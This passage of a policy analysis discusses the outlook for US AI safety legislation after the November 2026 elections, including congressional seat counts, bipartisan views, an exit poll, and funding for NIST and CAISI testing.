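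The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for bills like this one but did not guarantee that they would pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for compulsory safety rules on the most advanced models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while Trump is president. One new member, William Lawrence of Michigan, has called for a pause on AI development. In an exit poll that the firm cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may have cared about electricity bills rather than safety.

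Funding hasn't changed yet either. The federal government was running on a stopgap budget due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its 2027 proposal, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but gives no figure for CAISI. If Congress makes developers' legal duties depend on government tests, it will also need to fund those tests. Otherwise, deadlines will pass and companies will release their models without government testing.
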